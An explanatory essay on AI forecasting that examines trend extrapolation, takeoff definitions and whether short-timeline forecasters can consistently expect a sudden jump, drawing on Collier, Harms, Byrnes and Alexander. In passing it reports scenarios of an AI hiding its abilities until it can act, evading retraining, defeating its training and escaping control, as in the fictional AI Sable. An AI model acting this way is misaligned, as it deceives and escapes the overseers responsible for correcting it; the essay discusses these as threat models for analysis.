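# Can forecasters who extrapolate smooth trends to near-term transformative AI also expect a sudden jump?

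## What is extrapolated, and what takeoff means

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly want to know when AI will reach a given level of ability and how fast it will improve after that. A forecast of the date is a *timeline*, and a short timeline puts the date within about ten years. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Many short timelines are based on smooth trends. Computing power, test scores and the length of the tasks that AI can finish have grown steadily for years, and forecasters extend these trends until they reach a level that would transform the economy. Some of the same forecasters also expect a sudden leap in ability. Critics find this combination suspect, because it seems that anyone who relies on a smooth trend to predict the date should also give it some weight in predicting what comes next. Whether the critics are right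 depends partly on what the trends measure and partly on what the forecasters think will be sudden.

### Timelines and their targets

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what level of ability it refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND compared two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some gap makes sense, since automating labor takes deployment as well as ability, but 69 years is a long time for deployment to take. Even when the target stays the same, changing how the question is framed can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

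In *trend extrapolation*, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extends it to see when it crosses the target. Surveys and prediction markets collect opinions instead. AI forecasters mostly extrapolate four quantities.

### The quantities that forecasters extend

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to build a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieve this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips, and the cost of training grows about 3.5 times a year as a result. A forecast of compute is therefore largely a forecast of spending and construction. To predict what a model can do, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how capabilities depend on compute.

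Scaling laws supply part of that relation. A language model learns by predicting the next word or word-fragment (a *token*) in a text, and its *loss* is a measure of how badly the predictions miss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that loss fell along a simple curve. When a developer spends compute C in the most efficient way, the curve is

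L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The small exponent means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. What impressed forecasters was the regularity, which held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve has to flatten before loss reaches zero. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), builds the flattening in by adding a floor below which loss cannot fall, and treats any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

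Loss still does not tell anyone which jobs a model can do. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark makes a poor ruler for long-run trends: early models all score near zero on it, and within a few years, sometimes months, the best ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that

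score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the researchers could solve for all the unknowns at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, at 0.55 units a year, even though the calculation did not use dates. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

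The method reduces ability to a single number, which hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark involving images. The units are also hard to interpret. A year's progress was about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two models that OpenAI released in 2025, so a naive three-year forecast is for three more steps of that size. Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone has good intuitions about which tasks a system a few such steps ahead could perform.

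The *time horizon* is meant to be a more readable unit. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, devised it for AI that works through multi-step tasks on a computer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The researchers timed professionals' successful attempts at most of a set of 170 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Across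 the models from GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks newer models, explains that a time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI runs. On tasks it completes, the AI is usually several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed at another third, so the figure doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid work lacks.

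Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit and which scale to use. In the original data, METR found that an exponential, with its constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, so a straight line on their scale corresponds to exponential growth on METR's. The same series of models can therefore show steady progress on one scale and explosive progress on the other.

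### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the best AI has a time horizon of one hour and that horizons double every six months. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon must double about 7.4 times (the base-2 logarithm of 167). At six months each, those doublings take about 44 months, or 3.7 years.

The same sum yields a date for any other target, and for any other doubling time:

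| Target | Human working hours | Doublings from one hour | Years, doubling every 6 months | Years, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Working week | 40 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Working month | 167 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Working year | 2,000 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Two people could agree on 3.7 years while disagreeing about the speed of progress and the level that matters. The date also depends on the required reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, though both doubled at nearly the same rate. At six months per doubling, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent moves the date 12 to 16 months later.

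Choosing a row of the table as the target requires a judgement, separate from the curve, about which level of ability would matter. Kwa and colleagues chose the working month partly because Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would also surpass humans at such things as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about when new employees start to be useful, which suggests that an AI with that horizon could pick up the background knowledge a job requires. These are arguments about the nature of work, so someone who finds them weak can accept every data point and still reject the forecast. The projection covers a month of software work, which is narrower than what Ngo had in mind.

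Their central estimate for that milestone was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. The interval reflects measurement noise but not the possibility that the trend will change or that the test tasks are too unlike real work. They say most of the uncertainty comes from those two possibilities.

### How long takeoff lasts, and how smooth it is

A timeline forecasts when AI will reach some target, while takeoff concerns what happens around and after that point. Forecasters have described takeoff in ways that are easy to confuse. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Any such figure depends on which events mark the start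 and end of takeoff. Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, starts counting when AI can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value. He expects AI to go from there to 100 percent in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that, according to the blog essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

The smoothness of a takeoff is separate from its length. Progress is smooth if it comes through many small improvements or a steady increase in scale, and abrupt if a few large steps account for most of it. A takeoff can be smooth and still very short. The same essay compares smooth but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, where neighbouring points differ little in height but the slope is steep. A takeoff can also be abrupt and long, if a single breakthrough produces human-level AI and further gains then come slowly.

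Many writers say "slow" when they mean smooth, which blurs the two. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects that a smooth takeoff may well finish earlier. If AI improves gradually, developers can use each version to help build the next, whereas they don't have that help in the years before a late breakthrough. A commenter on the post uses an example to separate speed and smoothness from timelines. Suppose AI gets all the way to superintelligence through larger training runs alone. Superintelligence needs 10³⁴ operations, and the first AI able to transform the economy needs about a third as many. Developers might take many years to reach the lower figure, but if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, they would reach the higher one about nine months later. The takeoff would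 be smooth and the timeline long, but there would be very little time to react.

The best-known precise definition of "slow takeoff" comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which argued that takeoff would probably be slow. Takeoff is slow by this definition if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, since in a growing economy output also doubles over any four years that include the one-year doubling.

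World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling, which is faster growth than the world economy has ever known, followed by a one-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, output would double in one year without first doubling over four, and the world might look fairly ordinary until shortly before it became unrecognisable. AI Impacts searched the historical record for doublings that were not preceded by one taking four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period with fairly sparse records. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

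Anyone can use published statistics to check whether Christiano's definition is met. But it ties takeoff to AI's economic effects, which can lag behind its abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a fast takeoff since 2008, pointed out to Christiano that regulators may keep useful AI off the market, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it could act on them. In either case, AI's abilities could improve smoothly while economic output barely changed, and the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's definition.

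The idea of an *intelligence explosion* underlies much of the dispute. This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that begins once AI does much of the work of AI research. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and human effort no longer determines how fast progress goes. Christiano also expects this runaway growth, but he thinks AI that is mediocre at improving AI will arrive before AI that is great at it, so people will be able to see the acceleration build.

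## The charge of inconsistency, and whom it applies to

Critics who distrust the mix of smooth trend and sudden leap are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The forecaster is confident that powerful AI is near because of smooth trends.
2. Trusting a trend means trusting that progress will stay smooth.
3. A sudden jump would break that smoothness.

The forecaster must therefore give up either the near date or the jump. How damaging this is depends on whether the critics mean that the two beliefs contradict each other, that the evidence for one undermines the other, or that the forecaster uses evidence selectively.

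Forecasters who extrapolate smooth trends and also expect a sudden jump rarely contradict themselves outright. A forecaster might expect time horizons to keep doubling every six months until AI can do a month of software work, and expect a leap after that. Both claims can be true because they cover different periods. They would conflict only if trusting a trend meant expecting it to continue forever, which hardly anyone who fits curves believes. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, pointed out that their own scaling law has to flatten at some point.

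The worry about undermined evidence is harder to dismiss. Suppose the forecaster is 80 percent sure that the trend will hold for the next four years, and knows of nothing that makes one year different from another. The chance of a break in any single year is then about 5 percent, since a 94.6 percent chance of holding each year gives an 80 percent chance of holding for all four. If the forecaster also sees a 50 percent chance of a leap in the fifth year, the yearly risk of a break rises about ninefold, just as the trend reaches the target. The risk may really rise then, but the smooth record can't be the reason for thinking so. The forecaster needs separate grounds for believing that something changes at that point.

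A forecaster uses evidence selectively if they cite the trend when it suggests that powerful AI is close but dismiss it, without a reason for the difference, when it suggests that progress will be gradual. This is a fault in their reasoning, but their beliefs that powerful AI is near and that it will arrive in a sudden jump could still both be true. A critic who makes this charge has to look at how the forecaster has handled evidence on both sides.

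### Collier's review

Clara Collier (2025) brought a charge of this last sort against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *More Was Possible*, her review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building one.

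Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity will get only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this makes sense only if superintelligence will be so unlike existing AI that studying existing AI can't prepare anyone for it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she expects more than one attempt. But Yudkowsky and Soares also have to convince ordinary readers that superintelligence is a serious prospect. In her view, by far the most compelling argument for that is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps getting better. This improvement has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which play no part in MIRI's account of how superintelligence arrives. Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because they need present progress to make the danger credible but then have to treat it as uninformative about what the danger will be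 like.

She supports this with the history of their views. The book stresses that developers "grow" modern AI through training instead of designing it by hand, so nobody can simply write good values into it. Yet Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would end up with alien values, when he assumed that programmers *would* design it by hand, and he kept that conclusion after the technology changed completely. Collier also objects to the book's use of Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that became hostile to a journalist in 2023. The book presents Sydney as a sign of how strangely AI can develop, but leaves out that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She found two sentences on a fast takeoff in the introduction and no defence of the idea anywhere in the book.

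A conclusion can reasonably stay the same when the way AI is built changes, if the argument for it never depended on how AI is built. Collier anticipates this reply and asks why, in that case, the authors spend so long on how current AI works. Her question is fair, and the answer determines whether premise 1 is true of them. Her charge also differs from the three-premise argument because it concerns whether superintelligence is *credible*, while the premise concerns whether it is *near*, and the evidence for the two may differ.

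### What extrapolation assumes

Premise 2 also has a source in the methods literature. In their review of forecasting, Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of trend extrapolation that it "assumes continuity" and cannot predict discontinuities. They make this point about the method and don't apply it to any forecaster. An extended curve contains no jump because the person who drew it assumed there would be none, so its smoothness past the last data point can't be evidence that no jump will come. It follows only that a forecaster who expects a jump must base that expectation on something other than the curve.

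Sarma and colleagues count plateaus as discontinuities, as well as leaps. A trend fragile enough to break upward may also be fragile enough to stall, which would push the date back. Someone who doubts the trend for general reasons, such as that trends often fail, should therefore widen the forecast in both directions. Expecting an upward break in particular requires a specific mechanism. In the same review, Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, which would make little sense if using a trend meant ruling out a break.

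### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a trend

Max Harms (2025) replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that Collier had misjudged what the book's argument depends on. Harms, who also works at MIRI, thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and reports that Yudkowsky does too. But he went through the book's main claims and found that they don't depend on such an explosion. These include the claims that machines will eventually surpass people at everything, that nobody knows how to give such machines reliable values, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. In the fictional scenario in the middle of the book, the authors deliberately kept their AI, Sable, from improving itself very much until it had taken control.

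Harms adds that Collier treats "continuous" as if it meant slow. He notes that the scenario AI 2027 extends a predictable trajectory and arrives at an intelligence explosion. To her question about why the book dwells on current systems, he answers that they are familiar to readers and show both how little researchers understand of what goes on inside an AI and which tools developers have for shaping one. He says the book makes clear that language models are not guaranteed to ever reach superintelligence. On this account, the book uses current AI to illustrate the problem and does not use its rate of progress to predict a date.

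In the comments under Harms's post, Collier agreed that she had been careless about the differences between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, and had chosen the most extreme wording. She still held that the scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level general AI and its predecessors. Sable's developers have it think for sixteen hours one night, and in that time it works out how to improve itself, defeat its training and escape. No earlier model in the story could do anything like this.

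Another commenter thought she had misread the story. Sable's predecessors had already considered ways to avoid retraining, and Sable is the first one clever enough for a plan to work, which has to happen at some point in any continuous story too. The leap comes from three technical advances by its developers. The commenter compared them with the advances that separated OpenAI's GPT-4 from GPT-5: training with access to tools, training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and heavy use of data written by other AIs. By that standard, Sable's story is somewhat more abrupt than present trends suggest, but not magical. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Harms at MIRI, has said that the authors modelled the sixteen-hour run on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, which had recently done unusually well on a test of abstract puzzles. In his view, the field regularly advances by steps of that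 size, and they form a fairly smooth curve over a long enough period.

Collier answered that the authors' position is inconsistent. If Sable only does more of what earlier models did, what developers learned from those models should help them contain it. If those lessons don't carry over, something has changed abruptly, even if the curve looks smooth. This is the best point in her rejoinder, because it doesn't depend on how large a step must be to count as a jump.

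Harms and Bensinger both reply that today's safety work is relevant but insufficient. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Everything engineers already knew about spacecraft would be useful, but they would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. Bensinger compares it to a general whose army grows steadily, by one soldier a day. Tests of his loyalty while he is too weak for a coup may not show what he will do once a coup could succeed. These examples show that smooth progress is compatible with a single decisive attempt, but an analogy can't establish how much practice on weaker systems will help with that attempt.

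Collier and Harms were closer on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Collier said that she too thinks the risk is unacceptably high, but she objected to Yudkowsky and Soares claiming certainty. She thought their case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but couldn't see how it could be *certain* without one. Harms agreed that the book doesn't establish certainty, though he didn't think it had to. Her remaining charge is mainly that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident about the outcome. That is a serious criticism of a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it has little to do with how they predict when AI will arrive.

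### How long a trend line lasts

Bensinger denies that the book needs a trend, and he also doubts that present trends will continue all the way to superintelligence. AI can improve in many ways, and progress would stay slow and steady only if all of them kept to their present trend lines indefinitely. More commonly, he says, a trend line is useful for a few years, then something changes and a different line becomes more useful. He admits that some last much longer. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held for decades, though he suspects this was partly because the chip industry used it as a target.

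He also warns against defending trend extrapolation with a measure chosen after the fact. Once a change has happened, people can often find some older measure that continued smoothly through it. But forecasters may not have been watching that measure beforehand, so its continuity doesn't show that they could have relied on the trends they were following. Even a trend that holds may be of little use for predicting practical consequences, since nobody knows at which point on the curve a particular ability will appear.

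Anyone who accepts all this should be wary of a precise short timeline. Bensinger thinks a trend line stays useful for only a few years. A forecast that AI will reach month-long tasks in 3.7 years covers most of that period, and one that extends the same line to superintelligence goes well past it. He would be inconsistent if he used the line to predict a date, but he doesn't. He advises people not to gamble on the trends staying smooth, and that advice requires only a real possibility that they won't.

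A commenter on Harms's post disputed Collier's view that present AI is the best reason to expect much more advanced AI. The commenter argued that the case for taking superintelligence seriously was already clear decades ago, because human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, brains have limits that machines need not share, and it would be odd if progress stopped for good before reaching those limits. The mathematician I. J. Good foresaw superintelligent machines in the 1960s, when there was nothing like a language model to extrapolate from. These arguments don't depend on a trend, so they defeat premise 1 with respect to the *possibility* of superintelligence.

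It doesn't defeat the premise when the question is how soon superhuman AI will arrive. The same commenter added that the pace of current progress is very relevant to that question. Good's reasoning would have been just as sound in 1965 as in 2025, so it can't explain why anyone should expect superintelligence in the 2030s in particular. Readers of the book who conclude that the danger is close are probably relying on the progress they see around them, whatever the authors' own reasons are. Collier has noticed something real about how the argument persuades people, even if she is wrong about what it logically requires.

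### A jump from a different kind of algorithm

Premise 1 does not apply to Steven Byrnes, who expects a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group working on a new kind of AI will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. ("Foom" is an old nickname for a very sudden takeoff.) He doesn't base this on the progress of language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge them or improve their training.

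His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Yet with this one design, which evolved on the African savannah, humans invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that researchers have so far compensated with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. Nobody knows how the cortex works, though many people are trying to find out.

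From this Byrnes derives numbers far off any current trend line. He guesses that the new kind of AI could learn to human level, from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which he thinks a single gaming chip could supply. Once the new approach is doing anything impressive, he expects it to need no more than about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He contrasts this with AI 2027, which estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. He considers today's curves relating compute to performance irrelevant because they describe a different algorithm.

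Someone who reasons this way commits none of the three faults. Byrnes doesn't use the trend to predict either the date or the jump, so he isn't relying on it selectively. The smooth record of language models is also weak evidence against him, because he agrees that these models may keep improving smoothly. He does have to defend his claims that a much better algorithm remains undiscovered and that it will be nearly complete when it arrives.

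Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time. He expects language models to help only modestly in discovering the next kind of AI, much as software libraries and search engines help researchers now.

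A commenter on Byrnes's post disputes that there would be a sudden jump. The commenter expects researchers to build weaker versions of any new approach first and combine them with language models, so that the new approach would merge into existing trends more or less continuously. The commenter also expects it to become useful on very large clusters of chips well before anyone could run it on a gaming machine. If this is right, a new algorithm may change the trend without producing the kind of jump Byrnes describes.

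### What makes the jump near, if not the trend

Forecasters who give up the trend avoid the inconsistency, but if they are waiting for an undiscovered idea, they have no trend from which to estimate when it will arrive, and researchers can look for an idea for a very long time. Many people therefore object that someone who thinks AI needs a new paradigm (a new basic approach, as deep learning once was) should have *longer* timelines. The success of language models is what convinced most people that powerful AI might be close. If language models turn out to be a dead end, much of the reason to expect powerful AI within ten years disappears.

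Experts who expect a new paradigm tend to give later dates. Sarma and colleagues describe a broad group who think deep learning is a sound foundation but more scaling won't be enough. The more optimistic members expect general human-level AI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical ones in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, said in 2024 that getting there would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer.

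Byrnes's forecast is consistent with this. He says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody really knows. Most of that range lies more than ten years out, so he only partly counts as someone with a short timeline. He answers those who think it too soon by pointing out that GPT-4 appeared in 2023, five years after what he counts as the beginning of language models, and that deep learning was a marginal field as recently as 2012. He thinks the next approach could move even faster, since it won't have to wait for huge data centres or a new generation of trained engineers. He tells those who expect AI sooner that researchers don't seem close enough to the missing idea to find it within five years, though he doesn't rule that out.

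These arguments rest on how fast past paradigms grew once they had started. They make the lower end of his range believable, but they are much weaker evidence about when the next paradigm will start, which is the objection's main concern. Byrnes seems content to leave that open, because he thinks people should be preparing now whether the date is five years away or twenty-five.

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that some things about the future are easy to predict, but that the arrival date of a technology is not, even for someone who sees that it is possible and how much it will matter. Their example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he helped to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939,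 he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been extremely useful to know.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, since people who name no date can't have taken it from a trend. The title of their book is a conditional for the same reason. If anyone builds superintelligence, the rest follows, whenever that happens. But Szilard's case shows the limits of this answer. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and helped to write the warning in 1939, after other scientists had discovered that uranium atoms can be split. The idea gave him reason to think a bomb might be possible, but recent experimental evidence made it urgent, even though that evidence didn't supply a date. Anyone who says that superintelligence may come soon needs similar evidence, and the obvious candidate is the progress of current AI.

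That is still much weaker than premise 1. To justify urgent action, Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that nobody can rule out an early arrival, and rapid recent progress does show that, whether or not it stays smooth. A claim that superintelligence will *probably* arrive within ten years would need more support. If they based that claim on the trend, they would have to explain why the trend is a good guide to the date but a poor guide to what comes next.

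### Dating a new paradigm without a trend in ability

Forecasters can estimate when a new paradigm might arrive without extending any measure of AI's ability. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) does this using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has already lasted. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, date from 2017, nine years before he was writing, so he estimates that the next advance of that size is about nine years away. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he estimates about sixteen years for an advance as large as that.

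The rule also yields probabilities. If *t* years have passed since the last such advance, a simple version of it gives the chance of another within the next *x* years as

x / (t + x)

When *t* is nine, the chance reaches one in four after three years and one in two after nine, which matches Alexander's figures. The same formula gives the other values in the table.

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | One chance in four | Even chance | Three chances in four | Chance within ten years |
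|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as transformers | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 38% |

The middle half of the first row, from 3 to 27 years, is very close to Byrnes's range of 5 to 25. Someone who knew only how long it had been since the last big idea would therefore guess about the same range as he does. On these figures, arrival could plausibly be near or take several decades.

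The rule is crude, and its estimate depends heavily on which past advance one starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early type of neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 2009 the rule would have given about a 2 percent chance of a comparable advance within a year. The rule also doesn't show that the next big advance will be the one that produces general human-level AI. If two are needed, the wait could be much longer. Alexander thinks the rule tends to overestimate the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI is beginning to help them.

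Cheaper computing is another reason to think that a new paradigm might come soon. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime of learning, and in 2025 a training run of that size cost around $200,000. Many more groups can now afford to test ideas at roughly that scale, and the price is still falling. This argument relies on a smooth trend in the cost of an input. A forecaster can trust that trend without assuming that AI's abilities will rise smoothly, because cheap experiments might fail for years before one works. This kind of evidence therefore suits people like Byrnes, though it doesn't show how many experiments will be needed.

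Alexander has another argument, which supports a nearer date. He thinks extending the progress of language models may still give the best forecast, even if they never reach human-level AI themselves. Companies have little reason to bet on something new while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he argues, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives already on hand, and the one that succeeded would probably pick up where language models had left off and continue at the same rate. The trend could then still be used to forecast the date despite the change of paradigm, but there would be no jump. Byrnes can't use this argument, because he expects the new approach to start far behind language models and then rapidly overtake them.

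The charge applies most strongly to forecasts that take their date from trends in AI's abilities and also predict that those trends will give way to much faster progress. AI 2027 is the clearest example. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they never relied on the trend, but AI 2027 does rely on it, so it has to dispute one of the other two premises.

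## Four things a sudden jump can mean

Whether a sudden jump would break a smooth trend depends on what "sudden jump" means. People use the phrase for a large step on a measure, growth that is merely very fast, an abrupt change in what AI does to the world, or anything that catches people unprepared. One event can fit several of these descriptions, and a forecaster can expect one without expecting the rest.

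### A large step on a stated measure

In the strictest sense a jump is a *discontinuity*, a single step on a stated measure that is much larger than its earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sizes such a step by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once:

size = (new level − last level) / yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and has now reached 800. It has gained 200 units, or a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years substantial and those of at least a hundred years large. Because the formula subtracts the time elapsed, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in a day has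 no discontinuity.

These grades suit ships and cotton gins better than AI, where a step of even a year or two would be dramatic. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one hour, and time horizons double every six months. If a model released the next day could do a task that takes a working month, that would be a step of about 3.7 years, far short of "substantial". A ten-year step would be twenty doublings, taking the horizon from one hour to more than 500 working years.

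Actual steps have been smaller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly test whether an AI can exploit software weaknesses. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a leap at finding them. Anthropic's partners reported far more weaknesses than before, but they were also spending much more on the search.

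The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Against linear or exponential trends, the ships' tonnage made eleven jumps, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier trend, and their displacement made six. Neither made a jump of more than ten years when the trend was a hyperbola.

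A sudden jump contradicts a smooth extrapolation if it occurs on the same measure and before the forecast date. Someone who expects steady doublings to bring month-long tasks in 3.7 years can't also expect a jump worth two years of progress next year, because AI would then reach month-long tasks in 1.7 years. A jump in the fifth year wouldn't conflict with the forecast, nor would a jump on a different measure. For example, a forecaster who extrapolates training compute can still expect a jump in AI's abilities.

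### Growth that is fast throughout

Growth can be very fast without any large step. Davidson, for example, forecasts that AI will go from 20 percent of jobs to all of them in about three years. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks the most likely gap between those two levels is around 10,000-fold in *effective compute*, which counts better software as extra computing power. He expects effective compute to grow about tenfold a year until AI takes over much of the research. At that rate, AI would cross the gap in four years without any acceleration. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about AI 2027, that an early date for human-level AI doesn't imply a discontinuous path from there to superhuman AI.

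Growth can also speed up without a step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two years at the new rate bring as much progress as 3.8 years at the old one, so a forecaster who kept extrapolating the old trend would have fallen 1.8 years behind, even if no single model had jumped. Such a speed-up makes the forecast date too late, but the error builds up gradually, and the forecaster can correct it along the way. Those who expect AI to accelerate its own development are predicting another speed-up of this kind.

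Even at a constant growth rate, a smooth curve can look sudden to people who measure it badly. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. (Real IQ scores rank people against one another, so tripling one means little, but any measure that grows by a constant factor would serve.)

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
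|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective IQ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 24 | 73 | 219 |
| Gain since the year before | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 16 | 49 | 146 |

These values form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and anyone who had measured the first three accurately could have predicted the last. But suppose the only available test can't detect anything below 50. It shows nothing for the first five years. At the end of the sixth year it shows an AI somewhat below the human average of 100, and a year later it shows one far above almost any human. The AI passes 100 about three and a half months into the seventh year and reaches 200 less than eight months later. A rise from 5 to 15 takes about a year, as does a rise from 66 to 200, but Alexander imagines that the first would produce a paper in a third-tier journal and the second would transform society.

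A forecaster with an accurate measure could therefore extend the line to year seven and, without contradiction, warn that most people would experience that year as a leap because they aren't measuring the AI well.

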